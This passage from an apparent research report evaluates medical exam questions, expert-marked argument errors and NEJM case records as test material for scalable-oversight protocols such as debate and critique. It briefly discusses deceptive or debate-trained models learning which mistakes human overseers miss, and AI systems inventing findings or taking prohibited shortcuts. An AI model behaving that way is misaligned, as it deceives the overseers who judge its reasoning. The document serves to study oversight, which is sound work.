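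This suggests that familiarity gives a modest advantage, since accuracy stayed high on questions the models could not reproduce. But the test can mislead in both directions. A capable model might guess what an unseen question was about from a distinctive set of options. A model might also have memorised a question and its answer but be unable to recall them from the options alone. Easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct, which would create an accuracy gap without any memorisation.

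In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 308 newer questions, which Medbullets had posted from April 2022 onwards. GPT-4 scored 66.2 per cent on them and 78.6 per cent on MedQA. It may have memorised MedQA questions, or the newer questions may be harder. The 2026 results suggest that difficulty explains at least part of the gap, because all fourteen models still scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on the newer questions than on MedQA, even though the newer questions had been online for years by then.

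Direct estimates of contamination can also be unreliable. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, applied one published method to Polish exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. For Llama 3.3, a model older than the 2026 exam, the method estimated that 13.5 to 18 per cent of that exam was contaminated, about the same as for the 2015 exam. Unless the 2026 exam reused old questions, the method can produce an estimate that high when there is no contamination. Lasik and colleagues concluded that contamination was limited.

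A memorised answer matters for oversight even when it is correct. The overseer is supposed to judge a model's reasoning, but a model that remembers the answer may be making up its justification afterwards. Its persuasiveness on familiar questions may then be a poor guide to how it would argue on new ones. Medical students and residents who act as overseers have probably seen some of the questions too, because they revise from the websites that supplied MedQA. Where weaker language models are the overseers, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, their unaided scores may also partly reflect memorised answers.

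### How much the options give away

Anyone answering a multiple-choice question knows that one of a few listed answers is right, and removing even one option can raise scores. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 74.2 per cent on MedQA with five options and 78.6 per cent with four.

Removing the options altogether has a much larger effect. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked twelve models to answer in their own words, again with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. Average accuracy on the three sets fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. The two models with special medical training, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points respectively. The judge seems to have been fairly reliable, since a veterinarian who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

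Part of this drop comes from the questions themselves. One MedQA item describes a 67-year-old man who has smoked a pack a day since he was 20 and asks which test he needs. The answer key lists an abdominal ultrasound, which checks for a swollen aorta. American guidelines also recommend a yearly CT scan of the lungs for a smoker like him. The original question has one best answer because the scan is not among the options. Without the options, the judge marks a model wrong for recommending the scan, even though that is good advice.

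Lasik and colleagues dealt with this by removing the options only from questions that made sense without them. The best of their 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63 per cent on these. They altered other questions so that each still had a definite answer. In some they replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct". In others they broke up combined options such as "C and D are correct", so the model had to identify every correct answer itself. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 47 per cent on these altered questions, compared with 77 per cent on the originals.

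Here, too, a lack of knowledge explains only part of the drop in scores. Guessing the right option out of five is much easier than guessing exactly which of five statements are true, because the second task has 31 possible answers if at least one statement is true. The "none" option can also reward a model for choosing it too readily, which is why MediPhi, a small medical model, improved on the altered Polish questions. Even so, drops of about 30 points in two separate studies are strong evidence that a multiple-choice score overstates what a model could tell a patient without options to choose from.

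The options help overseers as well. A lay person can reject two implausible answers and question the model about the other two, or notice a clue such as the trip to Cancun. Someone asking a chatbot about a real symptom has no list of options, and the chatbot may never mention the right answer. An overseer's success on MedQA is therefore weak evidence that they could judge free-form medical advice.

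### What exam keys are still good for

Exam keys remain useful for comparing protocols in which the experimenters assign the answers that the model argues for. The model's accuracy then has no effect on how many wrong arguments the overseer hears, and errors in the key have a limited effect on the comparison. Suppose overseers choose between two options, 3 per cent of the keyed answers are wrong, and the other option is correct in those cases. An overseer with true accuracy p would score 0.97p + 0.03(1 − p), or 0.03 + 0.94p. A true difference of ten points between two protocols would be measured as 9.4 points.

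Licensing exam questions are also good enough for the pilot that any sandwiching experiment needs. In open consultancy, they work best with a weaker model, because its real mistakes far outnumber the errors in the answer key. Questions written after the model's training ended are preferable for both purposes, and experimenters should leave out any that refer to a missing figure.

MedQA's answer keys are poorly suited to testing whether people can catch a 2026 model's mistakes. Such a model's answers differ from the key on only about 68 questions in the test set, and physicians would have to recheck each one to determine whether the model or the key was wrong.

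## Medical arguments with expert-marked errors

A multiple-choice score records which option an overseer chose, but not why. For example, one question in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues' collection of expert-checked solutions, describes a 37-year-old woman who had a blood clot in her leg that spread to her lungs two months ago. She has taken an anticoagulant since, and the question asks which clotting factor comes first in the pathway that the drug targets. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from early 2024, chose factor X, which several newer anticoagulants block. A clinician objected that the answer didn't account for her blood tests. Her clotting was slow on one test and normal on another, which suggests that the drug targets the pathway that starts with factor VII.

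An overseer with no medical training might reject the answer "factor X" because it rambles through three types of drug before settling on one. She would get full marks, since the answer is wrong. But the correct answer to a harder question might also need to discuss several alternatives, and she would reject it for the same reason. Most experiments on debate and similar protocols have scored only the verdict, but Recchia and colleagues argue that nobody can be confident a protocol will generalise without knowing which errors the overseers identified.

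Right answers can also rest on bad reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of reasoning that invents a blood test result, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI systems used real records to answer 750 questions about hospital patients, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems gave the correct verdict in 65.3 to 76.1 per cent of cases. When the researchers stopped crediting verdicts that involved a prohibited shortcut, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points and the systems' rankings changed. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., 2026) found the opposite problem in tests on rare diseases, where some correct diagnoses in models' reasoning were missing from their final answers.

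### Adversarial MedQA

The first medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, Adversarial MedQA, has 319 exam questions from MedQA, each with a long answer by GPT-4 Turbo. According to the answer key, the model got 255 (80 per cent) wrong and 64 right, the same score that guessing would produce on questions with five options. Recchia and colleagues left out questions that referred to images or whose answers appeared on the first page of Google's results.

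Two clinicians worked on each question. One was always the same medical resident, and the other came from a pool of nine, most of them doctors practising in the UK. They chose their own answers and explained what was wrong with the model's argument. They could use the internet but did not have the answer key. They reported a median of 29 minutes per question, which suggests about 300 hours of work in total.

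Even so, the resident agreed with the answer key on only 52.0 per cent of questions, and the members of the pool on 50.7 to 58.8 per cent. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest three explanations: the questions were so hard that both clinicians got them wrong, the key was wrong, or the clinicians followed British practice where the exam required American practice.

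Difficulty alone is not a good explanation. The published agreement rates imply that the two clinicians agreed with each other on about 79 of the 97 questions. If they had simply not known the answers, they should have disagreed more often, although both could have chosen the same tempting wrong option.

Wrong keys probably account for some of the 97, because choosing questions that a model missed also selects for wrong keys. Suppose 2.9 per cent of MedQA's keys are wrong, as Saab and colleagues' physicians found by unanimous vote. Suppose also that GPT-4 disagrees with all of these keys and misses about 26 per cent of questions overall, as in Chen and colleagues' five-option test. Then about 11 per cent of its misses, or roughly 29 of the 255, would be on questions with a wrong key.

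There is less sign of a difference between British and American practice. A surgical resident in the pool who had passed all the American licensing exams agreed with the key on 57.1 per cent of 35 questions, the same rate as a doctor who had almost finished qualifying in the UK. With so few questions, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

A fourth possibility is that the model's answers influenced the clinicians, who could see them while they worked. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model was right only 20 per cent of the time. The resident's agreement with the model then fell from 69.1 to 57.6 per cent, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6 to 57.6 per cent. Each of these changes would arise by chance less than 4 per cent of the time. The pool's answers hardly changed. The warning contained no medical information, so the resident had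 apparently trusted the model too much beforehand. If the model did sway the resident, automation bias affected one of the experts whose opinions were supposed to establish the truth.

Recchia and colleagues marked the 97 questions as unreliable and tested models on the other 222. This excluded 95 of the 255 answers labelled wrong in the key and only two of the 64 labelled right. The remaining labels are better but still disputed, since the two clinicians agreed with each other on only 51.8 per cent of them.

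### The surgery arguments in CELS

CELS, another part of *FindTheFlaws*, covers contract law, evidence law, the constructed language Lojban and surgery. Its 55 surgery questions come from a textbook for medical students and are related to those that Recchia's group gave to lay overseers. For every question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote one argument for each of the two options, which produced 220 arguments, half of them for the wrong answer.

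A surgical resident and a British general practitioner then reviewed every sentence. They marked any that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong, and explained why. A sentence counted as flawed if both objected, ambiguous if only one did and correct if neither did. Of the 2,383 sentences, 1,306 (55 per cent) were correct, 479 (20 per cent) ambiguous and 598 (25 per cent) flawed. The average argument had about 11 sentences, nearly three of them flawed.

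These labels are more reliable than those in Adversarial MedQA. Three other clinicians reviewed 20 of the arguments, and their majority vote matched 91.1 per cent of the labels on which the original reviewers had agreed. But the researchers excluded ambiguous sentences when they tested models. Some of those sentences were probably fine, but others may have contained subtle errors that one expert noticed and the other missed, which are the errors an overseer of a strong model would most need help with.

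### How well models found the errors

Recchia and colleagues asked five models to judge the answers and surgery sentences and to explain any errors. A Claude model then compared each explanation with a clinician's. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers or flawed sentences that each of the five models caught, and the percentage for which it also identified the error the clinician described.

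| Critic | MedQA answers: caught | MedQA answers: error named | Surgery sentences: caught | Surgery sentences: error named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.1 | 66.2 | 84.7 | 81.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8 | 54.4 | 83.1 | 81.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.2 | 36.2 | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8 | 30.2 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.8 | 5.0 | 48.4 | 44.9 |
| Clinicians | 44.4 | 34.4 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

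On the MedQA answers, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet do equally well when only their verdicts are scored. But o3-mini named the error the clinician had described in about 85 per cent of the wrong answers it caught, compared with 69 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21 per cent for Llama. An explanation that differs from the clinician's may still be valid, because an answer may contain several errors and the comparison used only one clinician's description. But this seems unlikely to account for all of Llama's shortfall.

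The clinicians in the table were not the original reviewers. On the MedQA answers, the baseline is one clinician's judgement of each answer, and two of the models did much better. The clinicians were right 57.7 per cent of the time, while rejecting every answer would have been right 72 per cent of the time. This is only weak evidence that the clinicians were poor critics, because the exam key determined which answers were wrong, and doctors had disagreed with that key throughout the project.

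The baseline for the surgery sentences is a majority vote of three clinicians, and the best models came close to it. The clinicians saw only 39 flawed sentences, so their score of 84.6 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

### Newer critics

All five models date from early 2025 or earlier. More recent studies have mostly tested critics on errors that researchers planted, partly because strong models now make few errors for experts to mark. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports reasoning errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations, and in 1.7 per cent of evaluations for the three best models. At the lower rate, collecting 100 examples would take nearly 6,000 expert reviews. *MedGuards* (2026) attributes the shortage of annotated medical errors partly to the expertise needed to produce them.

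The most widely used planted errors are in MEDEC, a collection of clinical notes in which annotators changed one sentence of some notes to make it medically wrong. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, found that GPT-5 correctly judged whether a note contained an error 66.9 per cent of the time with a standard prompt and 78.5 per cent with an automatically improved one. Two doctors had scored 71.6 and 79.6 per cent in earlier work. A critic's low score may therefore reflect a poor prompt more than a lack of medical knowledge.

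An advantage of planted errors is that each faulty note has a correct twin. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) used pairs from MEDEC, *MedErrBench* (2026) and a Japanese collection. They counted a pair as correct only when a model flagged the faulty note and cleared its twin. Random guessing would get about 25 per cent of pairs right, and 13 of 15 open models did worse. One small model, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94.2 per cent of the faulty notes but cleared only 7.2 per cent of the correct ones. GPT-5 mini, tested only on MEDEC, got 42.3 per cent of pairs right.

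The two notes in a pair differ by a single sentence, so a model tends to give both the same verdict. It can therefore score below 25 per cent on pairs without doing worse than guessing on individual notes. Zhang and Beheshti also examined what the models quoted as evidence. Among the MEDEC pairs where a model flagged both notes, it quoted the altered sentence in the faulty note and the corresponding sentence in the correct one 38 per cent of the time on average. This suggests that a critic can quote the sentence containing an error without detecting the error. It may have picked out the diagnosis because that is the most important sentence in any note.

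*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve error detection with debate. Two copies of a model consulted different medical websites and argued if they disagreed. A judge that could not see the note then decided between them. With GPT-4o as debaters and judge, the system classified 69.1 per cent of 597 MEDEC notes correctly. Debate without the websites reached 55.9 per cent, barely better than flagging every note (52.1 per cent). GPT-5 with Myles and colleagues' standard prompt did better than the whole system, classifying 72.0 per cent of the same notes correctly. *BLUEmed* is evidence that medical references can reduce false alarms, but it doesn't test oversight, since the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

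*MedPRMBench* comes closest to the surgery part of CELS, because it has labels for each step of an argument. Zheng and colleagues started with sound reasoning on 6,500 medical questions and had language models insert errors of 14 kinds, which physicians checked. GPT-5.4 was the best of 20 prompted critics, with 75.4 per cent on a score that weighs faulty and sound steps equally. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached 86.6 per cent. It still missed nearly half of the cases where a necessary step was skipped and about a third of those where a safety check was left out. Omissions are presumably harder to catch because they contain no false statement to notice.

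These labels may exclude errors that AI models can't recognise, which a test of oversight needs to include. The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three AI models supported it, and they discarded 1,600 items that failed this vote. Some of the physicians may have been mistaken about those items, but others may have been right.

### Testing critique and debate with marked errors

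To test whether critiques help overseers, an experimenter could show them answers from Adversarial MedQA, give half of the overseers a critique from a stronger model, and ask everyone for a verdict and a reason. Suppose that overseers without critiques reject 50 of 100 wrong answers, 20 of them for the reason that a clinician marked, while overseers with critiques reject 70, but only 22 for the marked reason. The critiques have then improved verdicts on wrong answers by 20 points but barely improved understanding of the errors. They may just have made overseers more suspicious, so the test also needs correct answers to measure how many each group wrongly rejects.

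In CELS, the overseer can select the faulty sentences, so no AI grader is needed to compare explanations. The surgery part also has 110 pairs of opposing arguments that could serve as the opening speeches of a debate. Researchers could then use the labels to check whether the side with the right answer attacks real flaws in its opponent's case or persuades the judge with false claims.

The medical labels could help explain why debate becomes less accurate on harder questions, if it does. Recchia and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. Judges may find the arguments harder to follow without favouring either side, or the truth may become less of an advantage, so that both debaters resort to doubtful claims. Accuracy would fall in both cases, but training on the judge's verdicts would encourage dishonesty only in the second. No published debate experiment seems to have used the labels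 to tell the two apart.

Older models are still useful for experiments like these. Llama 3.3 was far worse than GPT-4o at identifying the errors in Adversarial MedQA, and GPT-4o was far worse than o3-mini. Llama could therefore oversee GPT-4o, and researchers could score the result against the clinicians' labels.

The source of the errors is a more serious limitation. GPT-4 Turbo made its mistakes while trying to answer exam questions, and the models in CELS argued for whichever option the prompt assigned. Recchia and colleagues warn that deceptive models, or models trained in debate, may make different kinds of errors. A protocol that helps people find accidental mistakes might fail against a model that has learned which mistakes people overlook.

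## Case records with a confirmed diagnosis

Published case records normally end with a test that shows what was wrong with the patient. This gives them a firmer source of truth than the answer keys in MedQA, which depend on the question writers, or the error labels in *FindTheFlaws*, which depend on the clinicians who reviewed the arguments.

The best-known series is the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, which Richard Cabot introduced in 1923 in the journal now called the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) collected all 7,102 records published between then and February 2025 for *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*.

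Each record comes from a clinicopathological conference, a teaching session at the hospital. The organisers present a difficult case up to a certain point to an expert called the discussant, who usually had no part in the patient's care. The discussant reasons aloud through the possible diagnoses, says which is most likely, and later writes up the argument. The record then gives the tests the patient's doctors ordered and the results. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) describe the published cases as puzzles that end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology.

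A conference like this already has much of what an oversight experiment needs. An audience hears someone argue for a diagnosis, and a test result then shows whether the diagnosis was right. In 1959 Ledley and Lusted argued in *Science* for evaluating diagnostic computers on difficult cases, and developers have used the conferences for this ever since, according to *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026).

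### Turning a record into a test item

Researchers begin by removing records that discuss how to treat a known disease. McDuff and colleagues dropped 23 of 326 for this reason. They then cut off each remaining record before it gave the diagnosis. The model received only the history of the patient's illness, which averaged about 1,040 words. The physicians in the study also saw the images and laboratory tables from the patient's admission, but not the discussant's reasoning or any later scan or biopsy.

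Larger benchmarks automate much of this work. Buckley and colleagues built CPC-Bench, a set of ten tasks whose main diagnostic task uses 377 records published since 2015. The model reads the case presentation and lists ten diagnoses in order. The correct answer is the text of the last section of the record that contains the word "diagnosis".

Both methods give the model all the evidence at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns 304 NEJM cases into step-by-step encounters. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, who has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. The participant, a physician or a model, can ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A separate language model, called the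 gatekeeper, holds the full record and releases a finding only when asked for it.

In early trials, the gatekeeper answered "not available" when the record did not mention a test. Participants could infer that they were on the wrong track, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none revealed the diagnosis. The invented results weaken the link to a real patient because, although the final diagnosis is still the patient's own, some of the evidence may have come from a model that had access to it.

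### Scoring a list of diagnoses

The simplest measures are whether the correct diagnosis comes first in the list and whether it appears anywhere in the top ten. Both require deciding what counts as correct. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* describes a patient whose diabetes was caused by pembrolizumab, a cancer drug. GPT-3.5 suggested side effects of cancer treatment in general, while GPT-4 named the drug and the diabetes. A strict grader would give GPT-3.5 no credit, though its answer points a doctor toward the correct diagnosis.

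Many studies use the Bond score, which measures how close a list of possible diagnoses comes to the correct one. A list scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, 3 if it contains something related that might have helped, and less if the related suggestion would not have helped. The choice of cut-off makes a large difference. OpenAI's o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52 per cent of Brodeur and colleagues' 143 cases and included it somewhere in its list in 78.3 per cent. Counting very close and potentially helpful suggestions as well raises the figure for the same lists to 97.9 per cent.

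List length also affects the comparison, because a longer list has more chances to include the right diagnosis. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, the conference discussants named about 17 diagnoses per case on average. In McDuff and colleagues' study, physicians could list up to ten but averaged 6.4 when working alone, while the model was asked for ten. It is therefore fairer to compare how often the right diagnosis was ranked first.

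Someone also has to decide whether two descriptions name the same disease. In the first version of Brodeur and colleagues' study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), two attending internists (fully qualified specialists in internal medicine) scored every list independently and settled their differences by discussion. Their initial scores matched for 84 per cent of the lists.

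Language models now do much of the grading. In CPC-Bench, GPT-4.1 judges whether a list of diagnoses includes the correct one, and its judgments matched physicians' on 86 per cent of 1,467 lists. The 14 per cent disagreement rate is almost as high as the best model's error rate, since that model was graded as missing the diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases. Some of those misses, and some of the successes, may therefore be grading errors.

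Nori and colleagues gave their grader, OpenAI's o3, a more detailed rubric. The model scores the proposed diagnosis against the true one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Its verdict differed from that of the researchers' own physicians on only five of 112 diagnoses, and the physicians thought it too strict in four of them. An experiment that offers two fixed options doesn't need a grader.

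### Physicians and models on the same cases

In 2023, Kanjee and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 conference cases. Its list of possible diagnoses included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 72.9 per cent of them. Brodeur and colleagues later reported 88.6 per cent for o1-preview on the same cases. These figures don't measure how well a doctor would have done.

McDuff and colleagues compared the diagnoses doctors made with and without a Google model that had extra medical training. They recruited 20 American board-certified internists with a median of nine years' experience. Two internists read each of 302 cases and first listed diagnoses without any reference material. One then revised their list using search engines and other resources, and the other did the same but could also use the model. Specialists in the relevant field, who had the full record, scored the lists.

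The table compares the physicians and models in the main studies. Where two scores appear, the first is the percentage of cases in which the correct diagnosis was ranked first, and the second is the percentage in which it was ranked in the top ten.

| Study | Physicians | What they had to do without | Physicians' score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, first lists | 20 American internists | All reference material | 15.9 / 33.6 | 29.2 / 59.1 |
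| McDuff and colleagues, search group | Internists from the same 20 | The model | 24.3 / 44.5 | 29.2 / 59.1 |
| Buckley and colleagues | McDuff's internists, on a different set of cases | A language model | 24 / 45 | o3: 60 / 84 |
| Nori and colleagues | 21 generalists in the US and UK | Search engines, language models and other online medical sources | 19.9 (one diagnosis) | o3: 78.6 (one diagnosis) |
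| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency patients on arrival | Two attending physicians | The patient in person | 55.3 and 50.0 (exact or very close) | o1: 67.1 (exact or very close) |

McDuff and colleagues' remaining result, the most relevant to oversight, is that internists who could question the model did worse than if they had copied its list. They included the correct diagnosis in 51.8 per cent of their lists, which was better than the search group but below the deference baseline of 59.1 per cent, even though they could see images and tables that the model could not. With 302 cases, the gap of about seven points is near the limit of what chance could produce.

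The model still helped the internists. By the specialists' scoring, those in the model group included the exact diagnosis in 29 per cent of their first lists and 49 per cent of their revised ones. They ranked it first 25.2 per cent of the time after using the model, against 15.9 per cent in the physicians' unaided lists and 24.3 per cent in the search group, which did not use the model. Compared with searching, the model seems to have put the correct diagnosis on more of the physicians' lists without helping them much more to recognise it, as an overseer must.

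Nori and colleagues' physicians worked under the hardest conditions. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The researchers banned search engines because the cases are online, and language models because they wanted to measure the physicians' own ability. On average, the physicians spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests at a simulated total cost of $2,963. Their average accuracy was 19.9 per cent, and the best physician scored 41 per cent. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases and the models' main scores cover all 304, but the models tended to do better on the recent cases.

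Microsoft's orchestrator, MAI-DxO, raised the models' scores further. It has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. With o3 the panel reached 79.9 per cent at $2,396 a case, compared with 78.6 per cent at $7,850 for o3 alone. A version that combined the conclusions of several panels reached 85.5 per cent. The doctor who looks for contrary evidence resembles a debater, but the same model plays all five parts and no weaker overseer decides between them.

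Doctors can solve more than a fifth of these cases. The physicians in the study were generalists facing problems from every specialty, without the colleagues or reference works they would normally consult. Buckley and colleagues also scored the original discussants' predictions. For cases from the 2000s and 2010s, the discussants were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for o3 and 70 per cent for GPT-4o. The scoring was probably more lenient than in the main test, since o3's first-place score there was only 60 per cent. Some discussants may also have known the answer, since the researchers had to exclude such cases from another experiment. Still, a suitable expert seems to have been about as good as o3, so specialists are a doubtful choice of overseer here, while generalists are clearly weaker than the model.

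The newest of these results appeared in *Science* in April 2026. On 101 conference cases, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis first, and in its top ten, more often than physicians from an earlier study. Brodeur and colleagues also tested a related model, o1, on 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two attending physicians each listed diagnoses from the written record at three stages. On arrival, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1 per cent of cases. At admission, o1 did so in 81.6 per cent and the two physicians in 78.9 and 69.7 per cent. The gap between the model and the physicians narrowed as more information became available.

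Two other physicians scored these lists and usually said they could not tell which had come from a machine. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion and did not involve treating patients or deciding in real time. The title of the 2024 version began with the word "superhuman", which is not in the published title. Both models are now old, and current ones would presumably score higher.

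### What the confirmation leaves open

A patient can be atypical even when a biopsy has established the disease. McDuff and colleagues note that the conferences favour rare diagnoses, known in medicine as "zebras", over common ones, or "horses". Nori and colleagues add that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. The benchmark therefore cannot measure false alarms, and a participant may score better by learning to prefer the stranger explanation.

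*JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, also runs a series of cases that its editors choose for their difficulty and unusual presentation. Chen and colleagues, who collected the newer Medbullets questions, gathered 1,524 of these cases. With four answer options per question, GPT-4 scored 67.3 per cent on the real *JAMA* cases and 66.2 per cent on the invented Medbullets ones. The cases that editors consider difficult were apparently no harder for the model than exam questions, so an experimenter can't assume that a model will make mistakes on cases that puzzle doctors.

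Conference cases also have to be solvable. McDuff and colleagues say that each contains enough clues for a specialist to reason towards the answer, and that nobody could write such a complete and coherent account at the start of a real consultation. Patients whose illness was never explained presumably don't appear. An overseer working with these cases therefore doesn't have to make one of the hardest judgements, which is whether the evidence supports any conclusion yet.

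People who write up a case already know the diagnosis, which can affect what they include. For example, a report that a patient's lymph nodes were not swollen shows that somebody thought to check them. When Buckley and colleagues deleted such normal findings, the share of cases in which models ranked the correct diagnosis first fell by about four to five percentage points on average. Part of that drop reflects the loss of useful evidence, since a normal result can rule out a disease, so hints from the choice of which normal findings to include probably account for less than five points. The test left in abnormal findings, which may also contain hints.

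Timing has a larger effect. o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27 per cent of cases after reading only the first event in each patient's history, and in 84 per cent after reading the whole presentation. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* describes another way to separate the evidence from the narrative. GPT-4 received each NEJM case either as the published narrative or as a list of findings that a program had generated from it. An oversight experiment could do the same, giving some overseers the narrative and others the list.

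Hindsight also affects the scoring. Suppose the evidence favours a common disease over a rare one by three to one, but a biopsy later reveals the rare one. An overseer who chose the common disease reasoned well but still scores zero. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave their graders rules against this bias in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, whose main finding is that AI systems often take unsafe steps on the way to a right diagnosis. The graders knew the final diagnosis but had to judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it. They had to accept any defensible alternative and could not penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support.

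Contamination is also a concern, since the records have been in print for years. McDuff and colleagues searched their model's training data and found passages of at least 512 characters from 16.9 per cent of the cases, none of them from 2022 or 2023. The model's top-ten score was 55.4 per cent on the cases without overlap and 59.1 per cent on the full set, but its first-place score was higher on the cases without overlap, so memorisation probably made little difference.

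Brodeur and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing cases from before and after October 2023, when o1-preview's training data ended, but their sample was too small to rule it out. The model listed the correct diagnosis for 79.8 per cent of the older cases and 73.5 per cent of the newer ones, a difference that was not significant. Those percentages imply 109 older cases and only 34 newer ones, so the six-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The results are therefore compatible with a 20-point advantage from memorisation. The 2025 benchmarks stop at cases from that year, so models trained since then may have seen all of them.

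The emergency cases avoid several of these problems, because the researchers selected the patients at random and took their records directly from the hospital's files. But these cases were harder to score. The two graders gave the same score to 54 per cent of the lists, compared with 84 per cent for the conference cases. Different physicians graded the two sets, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the right diagnosis is probably more open to dispute in ordinary patients.

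### An experiment with a general practitioner as judge

One of Nori and colleagues' cases would suit an oversight experiment. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal drank hand sanitiser and became intoxicated. When o3 worked alone, its hypothesis was antibiotic toxicity. It ordered an expensive brain scan and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached a wrong diagnosis. With the orchestrator, its hypotheses included exposure to a poison in the hospital from the start. When asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis.

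To prepare the case, a physician who takes no further part would cut the record just before the confession and the toxic alcohol test, and would also remove the title and the discussant's argument. A second physician, unaware of the answer, would then check the remaining text for phrases that give it away. The judge, a general practitioner, would receive this file and two options, antibiotic toxicity and hand sanitiser poisoning. The wrong option is useful because a real model favoured it, whereas one invented by an experimenter may be something nobody would believe.

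A judge who recognises the style of an NEJM case may choose hand sanitiser as the cause because it is the stranger answer. Experimenters could address this by mixing in files about patients with similar symptoms whose tests confirmed an ordinary cause. These files would have to follow the same format and be equally well written, or the judge would learn to tell the two kinds apart.

The judge first reads the file alone and gives a probability for each option, say 30 per cent for hand sanitiser. She then spends 15 minutes in a randomly assigned condition: consultancy, open consultancy, debate, critique, or more time alone with the file as a control. In a debate, one copy of the model would defend antibiotic toxicity, and another could reply that the timing of the symptoms suggests they were caused by something the patient took in hospital.

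A practitioner can judge each case only once, because what she learned the first time would affect her second verdict. Other practitioners would therefore judge the same case under the other protocols, and she would use a different protocol for her next case.

The models also need rules to keep them from inventing facts. In a pilot study, McDuff and colleagues found that physicians who asked about laboratory values missing from the case could get invented ones in reply. The models should quote findings only from the file, and a program should mark every quotation that matches it. The judge can't search the web, since she might find the published case, but she should have an offline drug reference and textbook. Banning all reference works, as Nori and colleagues did, would make her a weaker overseer than a practitioner at work.

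At the end she gives a new probability and names the finding that influenced her most. The experimenters then reveal the confirmed diagnosis. They can score a probability p for the correct answer as (1 − p)², where lower is better. Her starting estimate of 30 per cent scores 0.49. If a debate moves her to 80 per cent, her score improves to 0.04. If a consultant assigned to argue for antibiotic toxicity persuades her to lower her estimate to 10 per cent, her score worsens to 0.81. The finding she names would help show whether she was right for a good reason.

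To allow for hindsight, several specialists who don't know the answer would read the same file and give their own probabilities. If they average 40 per cent for hand sanitiser, a judge who finished at 35 per cent weighed the evidence sensibly, even though the test later confirmed hand sanitiser. The confirmed diagnosis would remain the main measure, because the specialists may make the same mistake as the judge.

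Comparing two protocols takes many cases. If judges are right 60 per cent of the time under one protocol and 70 per cent under the other, researchers need about 175 verdicts under each before the gap exceeds its margin of error. They need more if several judges see the same cases, because a misleading case will mislead many of them. The journal published about 37 suitable records a year over the past decade, so fewer than 20 would be too recent to have been in the training data of a model whose training ended six months ago.

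Using an older model solves much of this problem. The training data for o3 ended in May 2024, which leaves roughly 85 unseen conference cases by October 2026 if the journal has kept up its pace. Two or three practitioners per case under each protocol would be enough for a first study. o3 is still far better than generalists at these cases, but a pilot would have to confirm that the gap remains when the task is to choose between two options, which is much easier than naming a diagnosis.

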